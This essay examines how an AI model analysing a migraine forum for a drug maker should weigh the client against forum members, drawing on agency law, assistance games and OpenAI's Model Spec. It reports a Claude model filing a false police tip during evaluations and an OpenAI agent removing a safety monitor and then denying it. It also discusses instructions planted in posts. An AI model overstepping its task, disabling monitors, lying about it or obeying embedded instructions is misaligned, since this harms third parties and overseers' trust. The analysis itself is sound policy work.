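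| Platform | Message the account privately; may hold an email address | May have no staff trained for this |
| Moderators | Reply as people the member knows | Often unpaid, and not always online |
| Model | Flag the post at any hour | Can't check the facts or stay in touch |

The firm could try to find out who the member is, but this would make the false alarms much worse. Suppose it gave all 976 flagged accounts to an AI agent that identified people as successfully as the one tested on Hacker News users. The agent would find the real names of about 530 members who were in no danger. It would also name about 70 people who had not written the posts. Forum members would probably be harder to identify, but the firm would still expose far more people than it could help.

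Moderators are the best people to contact a forum member, with the platform as a backup, because they may know that she writes like this after every bad attack, or that she never has before. In a live support chat, the customer is already talking to the company. If someone tells a bank that they can't go on, the employee can respond with concern and immediately give them a helpline number. People who texted Crisis Text Line had even asked for a counselor, but a forum member hasn't asked the drug maker for anything.

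### A false tip to the police

The argument for letting the model contact the authorities itself is that it would be faster. A post may appear at three in the morning, when no reviewer or moderator is awake, and a model with internet access could fill in a form within seconds.

Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. On July 18, 2026, the model filled in the site's form to indicate that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site's records listed the false tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

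Philadelphia police learned of the false homicide tip only when Anthropic notified them on October 7, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended action, and says the cases the company had found so far had minimal real-world impact. The police reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

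The incident is weak evidence about how well a model would judge a suicidal post, because the model was not trying to protect anyone. It is better evidence about what happens to reports that a model sends to the police. A model put false information into a police system, and the police didn't know for almost three months. The spam filter caught the false report, but it might also discard a genuine warning from a model, and the firm would go on believing that someone had acted. With the detector described above, a model that contacted the police about every alarm would send them more than four false warnings for each correct one, and the warnings would usually lack a name or address.

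Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the police would still need someone to call back. A person at the firm can explain what the member wrote, correct an error and take responsibility for the decision to call. The model can alert that person at any hour, so the process keeps most of the speed of an automatic call.

### Planning a human route

The firm should decide how to handle dangerous posts before it analyzes any. It can borrow the basic rule for drug companies, which need not search a forum for harm but must deal with any they find. Under that rule, a one-time study of the archive would not need a separate suicide detector. The model would flag only recent posts that state an intention to die, and a trained reviewer would read each one with the surrounding thread.

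If the firm monitors new posts continuously, it will come across more people in danger while there is still time to help, so it should agree on a fuller plan with the moderators. The moderators should decide whether they want alerts and who will answer them at night and on holidays. The notice to members should mention the alerts, since secrecy was one of the main objections to Radar. Some members may write less once they know about the alerts, which is a reason to let the moderators, rather than the drug maker, decide whether to use them.

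When the reviewer thinks an alarm is real, the firm should send the moderators a link to the post, without a risk score or a profile of the member. A moderator can then write to the member privately, ask how she is and offer the number of a local helpline. If nobody answers the alert within an agreed time, the reviewer should call the platform's emergency contact. The emergency services should be called only when a post describes an immediate plan and someone knows where the member is, and a person should make that call.

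The drug maker should hear about suicidal posts only through its safety staff, and only when the drug may have played a part. Its marketing department should never get a list of frightened members. Once the moderators have taken over, the firm should delete its record of the alarm, including any count of each member's alarms. It can keep totals of correct and false alarms, which would show whether the reviewer is missing people or sending the moderators too many warnings to take seriously.

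## Can an AI serve a client and still owe the people analyzed something?

The drug maker pays for the analysis, and nobody pays the firm to look after a member who may be suicidal. Few people would object if the firm helped her anyway, because the client would lose almost nothing. The conflict is harder when protecting the members means giving the client less than it asked for. Suppose the drug maker wants the usernames of everyone who seems likely to quit the drug. The model works for the drug maker, and the members on that list have never given it instructions. Lawyers have long dealt with agents who serve one person and affect others, and computer scientists have tried to describe the same problem mathematically.

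### What an agent owes to outsiders

In the common law of agency, an agent agrees to act for a principal and under the principal's control, as a lawyer does for a client or a buyer for a department store. The agent owes the principal loyalty in everything connected with the work. According to *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), this duty bars the agent from privately profiting from the principal's deals, supporting the other side, helping the principal's competitors, or using the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes.

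Loyalty to a principal doesn't excuse an agent's wrongs against other people. A store's buyer who defrauds a supplier is liable for the fraud even if the store ordered it, and a principal can't authorize a crime. Kolt notes that agents must be honest with the outsiders they deal with as well as with the principal.

These rules would protect a customer in a support chat better than a member of the migraine forum. The customer deals directly with the bank's agent, so the agent may not lie to her. Agency law's rules on outsiders are mostly meant for people like her, who buy, sell or sign something. Forum members never deal with the model, so the rule against lying doesn't help them, and loyalty to the drug maker would give the model a reason to search their posts for anything the company could use. They would have only the law's general protections, which are few for people who post on an open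 American forum.

Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, argue that AI developers have neglected both loyalty and outsiders. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) would add loyalty to the user and a duty to disclose whom the model is acting for. Their idea of loyalty is demanding. In an example from Desai and Riedl (2026), *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, a customer tells a model to buy a phonograph for under $450. One shop sells it for $300, but the model pays $350 for an identical one at a shop that has committed itself to ending animal cruelty. The purchase is within budget, but the model has spent $50 of the customer's money on a cause the customer didn't choose.

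By that reasoning, a model that withheld the drug maker's list to spare the forum members would also be disloyal. Riedl and Desai conclude that a model should be loyal to its principal except when its actions would break the law. Their duty of disclosure would help the members more. They intend it for commerce, where a restaurant may want to accept a regular customer's AI agent but turn away bots that resell reservations. A forum could use the same disclosures to refuse a model working for a drug maker and admit one working for a patients' charity.

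Kolt draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same body of law. Agents often have several principals, and a trustee may have to treat all beneficiaries impartially. A model that serves only one user could harm other people, for instance by charging some of an online shop's customers unfair prices. Kolt therefore wants AI agents to promote a wider range of interests and values, but leaves open whose interests those are and what to do when they conflict. Desai and Riedl object that managers who try to serve all of a company's stakeholders struggle with the trade-offs, and may be unable to decide anything unless someone has ranked the interests.

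### Where the comparison with human agents fails

Unlike a human analyst, a model does not agree to take the job, cannot refuse an order and has no reason to fear a lawsuit. The Restatement of Agency, the standard American summary of agency law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt, Desai and Riedl use agency law to find problems that AI agents might cause, but do not propose applying it to software directly.

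Saying that a model owes people something is therefore shorthand for saying that companies do. If a member loses her job because of the list, she can't sue the model. Desai and Riedl warn that companies will exploit any confusion about this. After Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a fare that the airline didn't want to honor, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. An analytics firm could try the same excuse about a diagnosis its model had inferred. The drug maker, the firm and the developer all have duties to forum members, which they fulfill or neglect partly through the model's behavior.

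The comparison with human agents is more useful when instructions are incomplete, as they nearly always are. Agents have implied authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss says only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant may choose a $150 courier over a $75 one, since the boss cared about speed and didn't mention cost.

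If the drug maker asks only why people quit, the model can reasonably answer with totals, because names would add nothing to the answer. This protects the members without harming the client, so even a strict duty of loyalty permits it. If the drug maker asks for the names themselves, the model can't protect the members this way without withholding what the client requested. An agent must also tell its client what the client needs to know, so a model that leaves out some of the names should say so. Otherwise the drug maker might mistake a partial list for a complete one.

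### Adding up several people's interests

Computer scientists often study these problems with a model called an *assistance game*. In its basic form, a robot, which stands for any AI system, tries to achieve a human's goal without knowing at first what the goal is. It learns the goal by watching the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still studies this basic case, with one human and one robot taking turns to act.

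Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended the model to any number of people who want different things. If there are N people, each with a private reward R, the robot tries to maximize a single combination of their rewards:

W(R₁, R₂, …, R_N)

W might be the sum of the rewards, so a large gain for one person can make up for another's loss. Or it might be the smallest reward, so the robot does whatever is best for the person who fares worst.

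Forum members count in this calculation only if someone includes them among the N. If the only principals are the drug maker and the analytics firm, W has no term for the members, which is the same as giving them zero weight. An analysis that ruins a member's career then scores as well as one that spares her, provided the client gains the same from both. If the client cares what happens to her, perhaps because it fears bad publicity, her loss counts only as much as it worries the client.

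Including the members creates a new difficulty, because when a robot serves several people, each can gain by exaggerating. When it serves only one, it shares that person's goal, so the person has no reason to mislead it. Suppose a system sets an office's temperature to the average of what two workers request. If one requests 68 degrees and the other wants 74, the second can request 80 and get exactly 74. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a fuller version of the work, showed that for one widely used family of learning methods, a computer can quickly find the most effective exaggeration.

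No formula gets rid of this problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that a method of group choice is safe from such manipulation only if it restricts the group to two possible outcomes, lets one person choose, or picks at random between methods of these kinds. A simple vote between two options is safe, but if the client had one vote and the members had 6,000, the count would not reflect how much each stood to gain or lose.

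People can exploit a system that learns from everyone, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn conversation from its users, and within a day pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues describe this as a conflict between principals, since the company wanted Tay to imitate a normal person and many users wanted to be entertained. The pranksters succeeded by sending many extreme messages. If a model estimated what forum members want by counting posts, a rival drug maker could skew the estimate in the same way.

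Fickinger and colleagues suggest learning what people want from choices that have real consequences for them, so that someone who lies about her preferences is affected by the result. They tested the idea on a vote among three people with three options. When voters also felt the direct effects of their own choices, the share of possible preferences for which a voter could gain by lying fell from a third to a ninth.

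Ordinary forum posts have some of this quality. A member who exaggerates her nausea to influence the drug maker may get bad advice from the other members, so her posts are fairly good evidence of how she is coping. But they are poor evidence of whether she would mind being on a list, since she wrote nothing about that. The drug maker shows how much it values the list by what it will pay, and the members can't bid against it. Fickinger and colleagues point out that willingness to pay is a bad measure of what people want when some are much richer than others.

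### A list or a report

Some invented numbers show what difference the members' weight makes. The drug maker can have a list of individuals who are likely to quit, which is worth 100 to it and costs the members 150 in exposure and unwanted pressure. Or it can have an aggregate report, which is worth 70 to the drug maker and costs the members 10. If *w* is the weight on the members' losses, the two options score:

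List: 100 − 150w

Report: 70 − 10w

The report scores higher when 70 − 10w is greater than 100 − 150w, which requires a weight w above 30/140, or about 0.21. The firm could also cancel the study, which scores zero.

| Weight on the members (w) | List | Report | No study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 69 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −50 | 60 | 0 |
| 10 | −1,400 | −30 | 0 |

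Someone should choose the report whether they think a loss to the members matters a quarter as much as an equal gain to the drug maker or five times as much. Canceling the study becomes the best option only when the loss matters more than seven times as much. People who disagree strongly about how much the members count could therefore agree about this case. A robot that considered only whoever fares worst would cancel the study, because even the report leaves the members slightly worse off than no study would.

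The result is less secure than it looks because somebody has to supply the numbers. At a weight of 0.25, the report wins by only 5, so if the drug maker says the list is worth 110 instead of 100, the list wins. The members could also exaggerate their losses so much that no study could go ahead. Most likely, though, nobody would ask them, and their losses would be estimated by the analytics firm, which the drug maker is paying.

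The total also doesn't show who bears the loss. A loss of 150 could mean that each of the 6,000 members suffers a slight annoyance, counted as 0.025. It could also mean that 15 people lose 10 each because an employer or insurer gets hold of the list, and the rest lose nothing. The formula treats these outcomes as equally bad, though most people would not.

A fixed rule against lists of individuals requires none of these estimates. It bars the list regardless of the weights used or how much the drug maker says it would gain. But it would also bar a list that harms nobody, such as one of patients who had asked the company to contact them if they seemed to be struggling. And it doesn't help the firm choose between a report on nausea and a report on members' fears, since neither names anyone.

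### Four positions

The arguments so far support different policies for the model. With the numbers above, the drug maker would get the following.

| Policy | What the drug maker gets |
|---|---|
| Serve the client within the law | The list, wherever it is legal |
| Serve the client within fixed limits that protect speakers | The report |
| Weigh everyone's interests | The list, the report or nothing, depending on the weight |
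| Act as the speakers' fiduciary | Nothing, unless the members agree or the study benefits them |

Riedl and Desai's rule of loyalty within the law is the simplest policy for a client to rely on. It also lets legislators, who answer to voters, decide which analyses to forbid, and keeps an AI company from imposing its own values on its customers. But legislators wrote most of the relevant laws before a model could profile a whole forum for a few dollars. In the United States, the rule would probably allow an AI to produce the drug maker's list.

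The law has also never been people's only protection from companies. A human analyst told to compile a list of frightened patients might object, resign or talk to a reporter, and an employer has to allow for that. A model that can do the work of a hundred analysts and will carry out any legal request removes this check.

AI developers set some fixed limits. They train models to refuse certain requests no matter who is paying, and OpenAI's chain of command ranks the company's own rules above the instructions of the businesses that use its models, as Riedl and Desai explain. Professional codes work similarly. The ESOMAR guideline restricts copying posts from private areas, regardless of what the client would gain.

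The main objection to fixed limits is that they are crude. If the maker of the migraine drug discovered a contaminated batch, a list of forum members who had recently started the drug could save lives, but a rule against lists would forbid making one. The developer could add exceptions for emergencies and for people who have agreed, but clients would then try to fit their requests into them. Clients can also comply with a limit on personal data and still order the report on members' fears. To protect the members, the limits would also have to cover some purposes, but a model often can't tell what a client will do with a report.

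Weighing everyone's interests deals better with unusual cases. Among the lawyers, Kolt comes closest to this view, but doesn't propose a formula. Besides the problem of who supplies the numbers, the view has a serious weakness. Suppose a company ten times as large orders the same study, so that the list is worth 1,000 to it and the report 700. At a weight of 1, the list now scores 850 and the report 690. The harm to the members would be the same as before, but they would lose their protection because the client had more to gain. Most people think a patient's claim to be left alone shouldn't weaken because the company is larger.

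In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026), a philosopher at Durham University, doubts that any such calculation could settle the matter. LaCroix argues that nobody can say whether an AI system is aligned without saying for whom. A model that compiles an accurate list of members who are about to quit may be aligned with the drug maker but badly misaligned with the members. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", which here includes developers, companies and users, from "stakeholders", the people a system affects. The worst conflicts tend to arise when the two groups don't overlap. They overlap when bank employees use a model to summarize their own meetings, but hardly at all in the migraine project.

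One of LaCroix's examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. It is trained on records of past arrests, which depend on where the police have patrolled. The police then send more officers to the same neighborhoods and make more arrests there, which are added to the data. Residents supply the data and bear the consequences, but they have the least power to correct the system. Forum members are in a similar position. If a report says that patients mainly care about price, the drug maker may fund a discount program, and the members' posts about the discount will seem to confirm the report.

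LaCroix also argues that nobody can measure precisely how far a system falls short of complex social aims, because anyone with a reliable measure could use it to fix the system. If that is right, the figures of 150 and 10 for the members' losses are difficult to obtain, and any method of producing them already involves a judgment about what counts as a loss and to whom. Deciding who makes that judgment is then a matter of governance rather than engineering.

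One solution is to agree on a fair procedure, even if people can't agree on values. The drug maker and the forum's members might accept a panel that decides which studies go ahead. LaCroix thinks such procedures can reduce conflicts over authority but won't solve other problems. The drug maker would know far more than the panel about its plans for the results, and the model might still misread the posts. Companies also tend to have more expertise and time than the people they negotiate with. These problems are good reasons to give the panel its own technical adviser and access to the model's instructions, but they don't show that the panel would do worse than an analytics firm deciding alone.

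### Information fiduciaries

A stronger form of protection would require whoever holds people's data to be loyal to them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2015), the law professor Jack Balkin proposes treating digital companies as *information fiduciaries*, which take on special duties because of their relationships with other people. Doctors, lawyers and accountants owe their patients and clients care, confidentiality and loyalty, and Balkin would have companies such as Facebook and Google owe similar duties to their users. In a later essay, whose abstract appears in *Fiduciaries* (2020), Balkin argues that digital companies owe these duties because people increasingly depend on them and are vulnerable to them. The companies use what they learn about people to predict and control their behavior, and they sell others access to those people.

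The proposal applies quite well to the company that runs the migraine forum. Members depend on the company, can't see what it does with their posts and may have nowhere else to go. Selling the posts to a firm that will study members' fears looks like a betrayal of their trust, much as it would if a doctor sold notes about patients.

Balkin's idea that duties to people arise from a relationship with them fits the analytics firm badly, because the forum's members aren't the firm's users and have never heard of it. The forum's duties would have to pass to each company that receives the posts, or the forum could escape them by selling the posts. But a firm that copied the posts without permission would inherit no duties, because it received nothing from the forum. To cover that firm, legislators would have to impose the duties on anyone who analyzes the posts, which would mean giving up Balkin's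 idea.

Even then, the firm would owe loyalty to two parties. An agent may not support the other side in a principal's transaction, so a firm that promised loyalty to the drug maker could hardly promise it to the members too. A lawyer in this position could ask both clients for informed consent, but the firm can't easily get that from 6,000 people. The members also want different things. Someone who can't afford the drug might be glad to appear on a list that brings her a discount, while another member would be horrified to be on it.

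*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Khan and Pozen, 2019) is the best-known criticism of Balkin's proposal. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Under the proposal, a platform that makes money from its users' data would also owe loyalty to those users. Khan and Pozen wrote that a fiduciary with such opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction" (quoted in Kolt). They also fear that the proposal would leave business models built on pervasive surveillance in place and make people complacent about the platforms' power when stricter regulation is needed.

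Supporters have answered the point about Delaware, notably in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020). Companies obey many laws that reduce their profits, and investment advisers owe fiduciary duties to their clients even when they have shareholders. The law can therefore require a company to put its customers first in some matters. But an investment adviser makes money by looking after its clients, because they pay for loyal advice. The analytics firm is paid by the drug maker, and loyalty to the members would often mean turning down the work.

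Khan and Pozen's warning about complacency is harder to answer. A forum could call itself a fiduciary, promise to handle posts with care, and go on selling them to anyone who signed a confidentiality agreement. Members would be better off with a rule against selling posts for advertising, because a regulator could check whether the forum followed it without deciding what loyalty requires.

### Authority and interests

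A person can have a claim on how an agent behaves without having the right to give it orders. The case for making the speakers principals is therefore weaker than it would be if the only alternative were to ignore them. For example, a doctor whom an insurer hires to examine an injured worker reports to the insurer, and the worker can't tell the doctor what to write. But the doctor still may not injure the worker during the examination, and some American courts have held that a doctor who discovers a serious illness must make sure the worker learns about it.

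LaCroix uses "principal" for both the people who direct a system and the people it affects. This helps show that a system can fail people who never chose to use it, but it is less useful for designing a system, because the two groups need different things. The drug maker needs a model that follows its instructions about which questions to answer and in what format. The members need a model that won't expose them, misrepresent them or help anyone exploit them, whether or not they ever learn that it exists.

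Giving speakers authority over the model would be dangerous. In any of the forum's 40,000 posts, a member could tell the model to ignore its instructions and report that a competitor's drug is safer. If the model obeyed, one person could falsify a report meant to represent thousands, which would harm the other members as well as the client. The model should treat such an instruction as part of the data.

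The same applies to posts that ask for something reasonable, though the firm should respond to them differently. A member might end every post with "not for use by drug companies". She has no authority to stop the study, and the model should keep analyzing the other members' posts. Her request isn't an instruction the firm must obey, but it makes her wishes clear, so the firm should respect her interest and leave her posts out, as it would for someone who answered a notice.

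The drug maker's authority over the model also doesn't make the company's interests more important than everyone else's, and paying for an analysis entitles the company only to what the seller had a right to sell. A landlord can tell a locksmith which locks to change, but not to make a spare key to the tenant's diary. The locksmith can refuse without becoming the tenant's agent and without estimating how much the landlord would benefit from reading it.

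Speakers need some authority over the rules that govern the model, but not over the model itself. Before any client has made an offer, patients and moderators could help decide which kinds of list a firm may never produce and which exceptions to allow. The firm could then publish those rules so that people who object to them have something definite to challenge. A weight of 0.25 set during a model's training would affect the members just as much, but they would have no way to find out about it.

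## When should the model refuse or limit the task?

Published rules protect the forum's members only if someone applies them when a request arrives. The analytics firm could do this, but the drug maker is paying it. The company that trained the model can also train it to refuse some requests or carry them out in less detail. How well this works depends on how much the model can infer about the job.

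### What reaches the model

The firm would probably send the migraine posts to the model one at a time for labeling. Each call would contain a post, a list of labels such as "nausea" and "cost", and an instruction to choose among them. It wouldn't have to mention the drug maker, the other 39,999 posts or the purpose of the study, so a patients' charity could send an identical call.

The firm can therefore get a harmful result from requests that look harmless. Suppose the drug maker wants a list of members who stay on the drug out of fear. The firm adds "afraid of another attack" to the labels, and the model applies it to posts without usernames. The firm then matches the labels to the accounts in a spreadsheet. The model never produces a list of people, so training it to refuse such lists would not prevent this.

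OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model rarely has information about what a user intends, how the user will apply the output, or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Some duties can therefore fall only on the firm, because a model that labels individual posts can't check whether they are met. The firm has to post the notice on the forum, leave out members who object, delete its copy of the posts, and refuse if the client later asks for the posts.

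A model has more evidence of what a study is for when the firm gives it the whole project, including the client's brief, the files and the job of writing the report. The developer can sometimes detect more than the model can by looking for patterns across all of an account's calls, but this means another company is examining the members' posts.

### The chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, dated October 29, 2026, is based on five values, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026): faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

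The Spec ranks instructions in a *chain of command*. OpenAI's firmest rules come first, followed by its other instructions, those of the business that builds on the model, and those of the person who uses the finished product. Defaults that a business or user can change come last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with an earlier one and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

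In the migraine project, the analytics firm is the business. (OpenAI calls this role the "developer", a word that elsewhere here means the company that trained the model.) A drug maker's employee who types follow-up questions into the firm's software is the user. If the firm has told the model never to show usernames, the employee can't get them by asking. The firm can therefore use the chain of command to protect the members from its own client.

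The posts a model analyzes have no authority to instruct it. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model to treat any instructions in quoted text, files or web pages as information rather than as commands. In one example, a model sorting blog comments was supposed to label a cryptocurrency advertisement as spam, even though the comment included a claim, addressed to language models, that it was not spam. OpenAI advised businesses to mark such material clearly as data, because it can be extremely hard for a model to tell a hidden instruction from a real one.

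The model should likewise treat orders and requests in forum posts only as information. If a member has written "not for use by drug companies", the model can leave out her posts only if the firm has told it to.

### Text the client already has

The October 2025 version contained a firm rule against giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. In one example, a company wanted to propose a partnership to another firm's employees and asked for their home addresses, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The model was supposed to refuse to provide those details and suggest a better way to make contact. The same rule should stop a model from searching the web for a forum member's real name.

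The rule had a large exception for limited requests to translate, summarize, classify or reformat text that a user had supplied. OpenAI wanted models to comply with these requests even if the text was sensitive. If someone uploaded an alumni directory and asked for a table of names, class years and phone numbers, the model was supposed to make it. OpenAI reasoned that people who already have a text gain little when a model reformats it. It also told models to assume that users have the right to provide what they upload. On that assumption, a model would have helped Nielsen analyze the discussions that the company had copied from PatientsLikeMe.

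The analytics firm already has the 40,000 posts, so the exception would cover most of its work. This partly benefits the members, because if a model refused to label posts about depression or suicidal thoughts, the report would omit the people who are worst off. Even a 2% refusal rate would remove 800 posts, and those posts probably wouldn't be a random sample.

But OpenAI's reasoning is much more convincing for the directory than for a profile. The directory already lists people's phone numbers, whereas nothing in the forum archive identifies which of 6,000 people are about to quit the drug. Before language models, a firm with the posts would have needed months of reading to find out, so it gains a great deal when a model compiles that list.

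The exception may not have extended that far. OpenAI told the model to output only material from the supplied text and not to infer missing parts of content it would otherwise have to withhold. If the member wrote that she felt sick, labeling her post "reports nausea" is clearly acceptable, but labeling her "probably depressed" when she never mentioned depression adds new, sensitive information. Yet OpenAI also listed classification among the permitted tasks, so a firm could argue that it was only classifying her posts.

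The 2026 version puts more emphasis on privacy. Mowshowitz notes that its explanation of the purpose of the firmest rules now stresses preventing the exposure of private personal information. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that it also calls for models to respect contextual integrity. In the example, a user once told the model that she was pregnant, and the model must not reveal this when it drafts a message to her colleagues. The example covers only the model's own user, but the same reasoning would protect a forum member who has told only other patients about her pregnancy.

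### Surveillance, manipulation and people affected

OpenAI also sets "red-line principles" for every use of its models, and Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the new version. They forbid using the models for mass surveillance, which OpenAI classes as a severe harm alongside persecution, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI probably didn't mean mass surveillance to include a drug maker's study of one forum. Another principle commits the company to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI". Read literally, it doesn't cover forum members, because they don't interact with the model.

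The red lines also rule out manipulation at scale, which might cover an advertising campaign built on patients' fear of another attack. However, the 2025 version's detailed rule on targeted manipulation covered only political views. It would have stopped a model from writing an advertisement that used young Americans' fears to change their minds about China's government, but not one that used patients' fears to sell them a drug.

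People outside the conversation do count when instructions are unclear. In 2025, OpenAI told models to consider the likely preferences of third parties when interpreting a request. Newsroom America reports that in the new version, the value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. A model asked for a "detailed" report on the forum could reasonably take that to mean more detail about side effects, not about individual members. Professional norms might protect members further, but a medical researcher's norms are stricter than a marketer's, and the migraine study could fall under either.

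The model may not override a clear and permitted instruction out of concern for outsiders. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbade models to enforce law or morality on their own initiative. Of the four positions on loyalty, serving the client within fixed limits is the closest to OpenAI's.

### What the firm promises the developer

Businesses that use OpenAI's models also agree to its usage policies. Its October 2025 policies prohibited profiling individuals or inferring sensitive attributes from their behavior or personal traits. They also prohibited collecting or monitoring people's private information without their authorization. Like the EU's AI Act, they barred inferring people's emotions at work or in school except for medical or safety reasons.

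These policies prohibit many uses that a model can't detect. A list of members who are probably depressed would break them even if the firm assembled it from thousands of innocent-looking calls. OpenAI can suspend the firm's account, but only if it notices the violation. The members can't enforce a contract between two companies, and they would rarely learn that anyone had broken it.

The Spec and the usage policies divide the work sensibly in principle. OpenAI explained in 2025 that a model can't withhold all information that someone might misuse, and that it treats such misuse as a matter for the usage policies. In practice, this makes the firm responsible for most of the members' protection, and OpenAI may never check whether the firm keeps its promise to protect them.

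### Do models follow the rules?

Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from the developers' guidelines. It used the developers' models as judges and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

In a similar OpenAI test, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used AI to help write 596 short conversations that test 225 specific points in the Spec. A grading model received each answer along with the Spec and a note on what would count as compliance. It scored each answer five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was at least 6.

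| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

Part of the improvement comes from judging older models by rules that OpenAI wrote after it had trained those models. The scores also don't show how often models break the rules in real use, because the conversations were simple and everyday, with no attempts to trick the model. With fewer than three conversations per point, a model could handle the two or three privacy requests it received and still fail on the next. The grader was an OpenAI model, so it could miss the same problems as the models it graded, although people checked the grading notes against sample answers.

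A model working alone on a long task may also behave differently from one in a short conversation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed, the week before the new Spec came out, that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

None of these results shows how models treat people whose words they analyze for someone else. Guo and Wolfe don't give a separate figure for privacy. Researchers have also tested whether models respect the norms of different settings, but *Position* criticizes some of that work for considering only consent or sensitivity. In the migraine study, who receives the posts matters at least as much as consent or sensitivity.

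A better test would be easy to design. Researchers could give a model the same invented forum posts many times, changing only the client and its stated purpose, and count how often it revealed a username, guessed at a diagnosis or agreed to identify someone. They should also count how often it refused a harmless request, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Some of the tests should split a harmful job into many small requests, as a firm trying to avoid a refusal would.

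### Five requests about the migraine forum

Besides complying or refusing, a model can leave out details, ask what the work is for, or warn the client and continue. The best choice depends on how directly the request exposes someone and how much the client would lose from a more limited response. The table assumes the model can see the whole request.

| Request | Response | What the model should provide |
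|---|---|---|
| Why do members stop taking the drug? | Comply | Totals and a description of each reason |
| The same report, with typical comments and usernames | Comply with less detail | Paraphrases, and a note that it left out the names |
| Which fears keep members on the drug? | Ask about the purpose, or answer with a warning | The findings, but no advertisement that exploits them |
| Which members are likely to quit, and who seems depressed? | Refuse, unless the members agreed to this | Totals, without a list |
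| Who is the member who keeps criticizing the drug? | Refuse | Ways to respond without naming her |

Refusing to explain why members quit would not make them safer, and it would deprive them of a better drug. A privacy warning would be pointless too, because analysts would soon stop reading such warnings if models attached them to every ordinary report.

When the drug maker wants comments and usernames, the model can protect the members with little loss to the client by paraphrasing the comments and omitting the usernames. Paraphrases convey what people said, and a simple search won't lead back to the original posts. The model should say what it has left out, because the client may have a good reason to want the exact words, as the drug maker's safety staff do when they record a serious reaction.

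The request about fears is the hardest because the answer doesn't identify anyone and has good uses. A doctor who knows that patients dread another attack can talk to them about it before they decide whether to continue. An advertising agency can use the same finding to frighten them. The 2025 version of the Spec told models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, though it seems natural to ask which use the client has in mind. Such questions inconvenience honest users, and people with bad intentions can lie in response.

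These drawbacks matter less when the user is a company. If the firm states in writing that the study is for doctors and the findings end up in an advertisement, there is a record that a regulator or journalist could use. The model could also avoid interrogating the user by asking whether the report is for doctors or for marketing, because it would write the two differently. KIberblick reports that in the 2026 version, OpenAI wants models to state their assumptions or ask when something is unclear or sensitive.

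If nobody is available to answer the model's questions, as may happen in an automated system, the model should report the findings on fear and add that some of the frightened members also describe side effects that might be good reasons to stop taking the drug. If the client then asks for an advertisement telling those patients they will suffer without the drug, the model should decline to write it, because the request makes the purpose of the analysis clear.

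A warning leaves the decision with the client, so it helps when the client has overlooked something, such as the EU's special rules on health data. It does little to stop a client that already knows about the problem, and the analyst who receives the warning can delete it before anyone else reads the report.

A list of members who are likely to quit needs a stronger response, because someone can use it against each of them. The model should refuse to make one unless the firm's instructions say the members have agreed to it, for example by joining a support program that contacts patients who are struggling. The model can't verify this, and some firms will lie, but a firm that does is responsible for its false statement and can't blame the model.

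The model should refuse to identify an anonymous critic, whatever reason the client gives. Naming her singles her out for something she wrote and lets the client sue her, contact her employer or frighten her into silence. The model might also name the wrong person, since even the agent tested on Hacker News users got about one guess in ten wrong.

The drug maker may have a real grievance, since some critics make things up. It can reply on the forum under its own name. If it believes the member has defamed it, it can ask a court to order the platform to identify her, and a judge will decide whether the case is strong enough. If her criticism describes a side effect, the company may have to report it, but it doesn't need her name for that.

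### Is refusal paternalistic?

A client could object that it is a lawful business and doesn't need moral guidance from software. OpenAI has some sympathy for this view. In one example from its 2025 text, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model is supposed to write it without lecturing the user on ethics.

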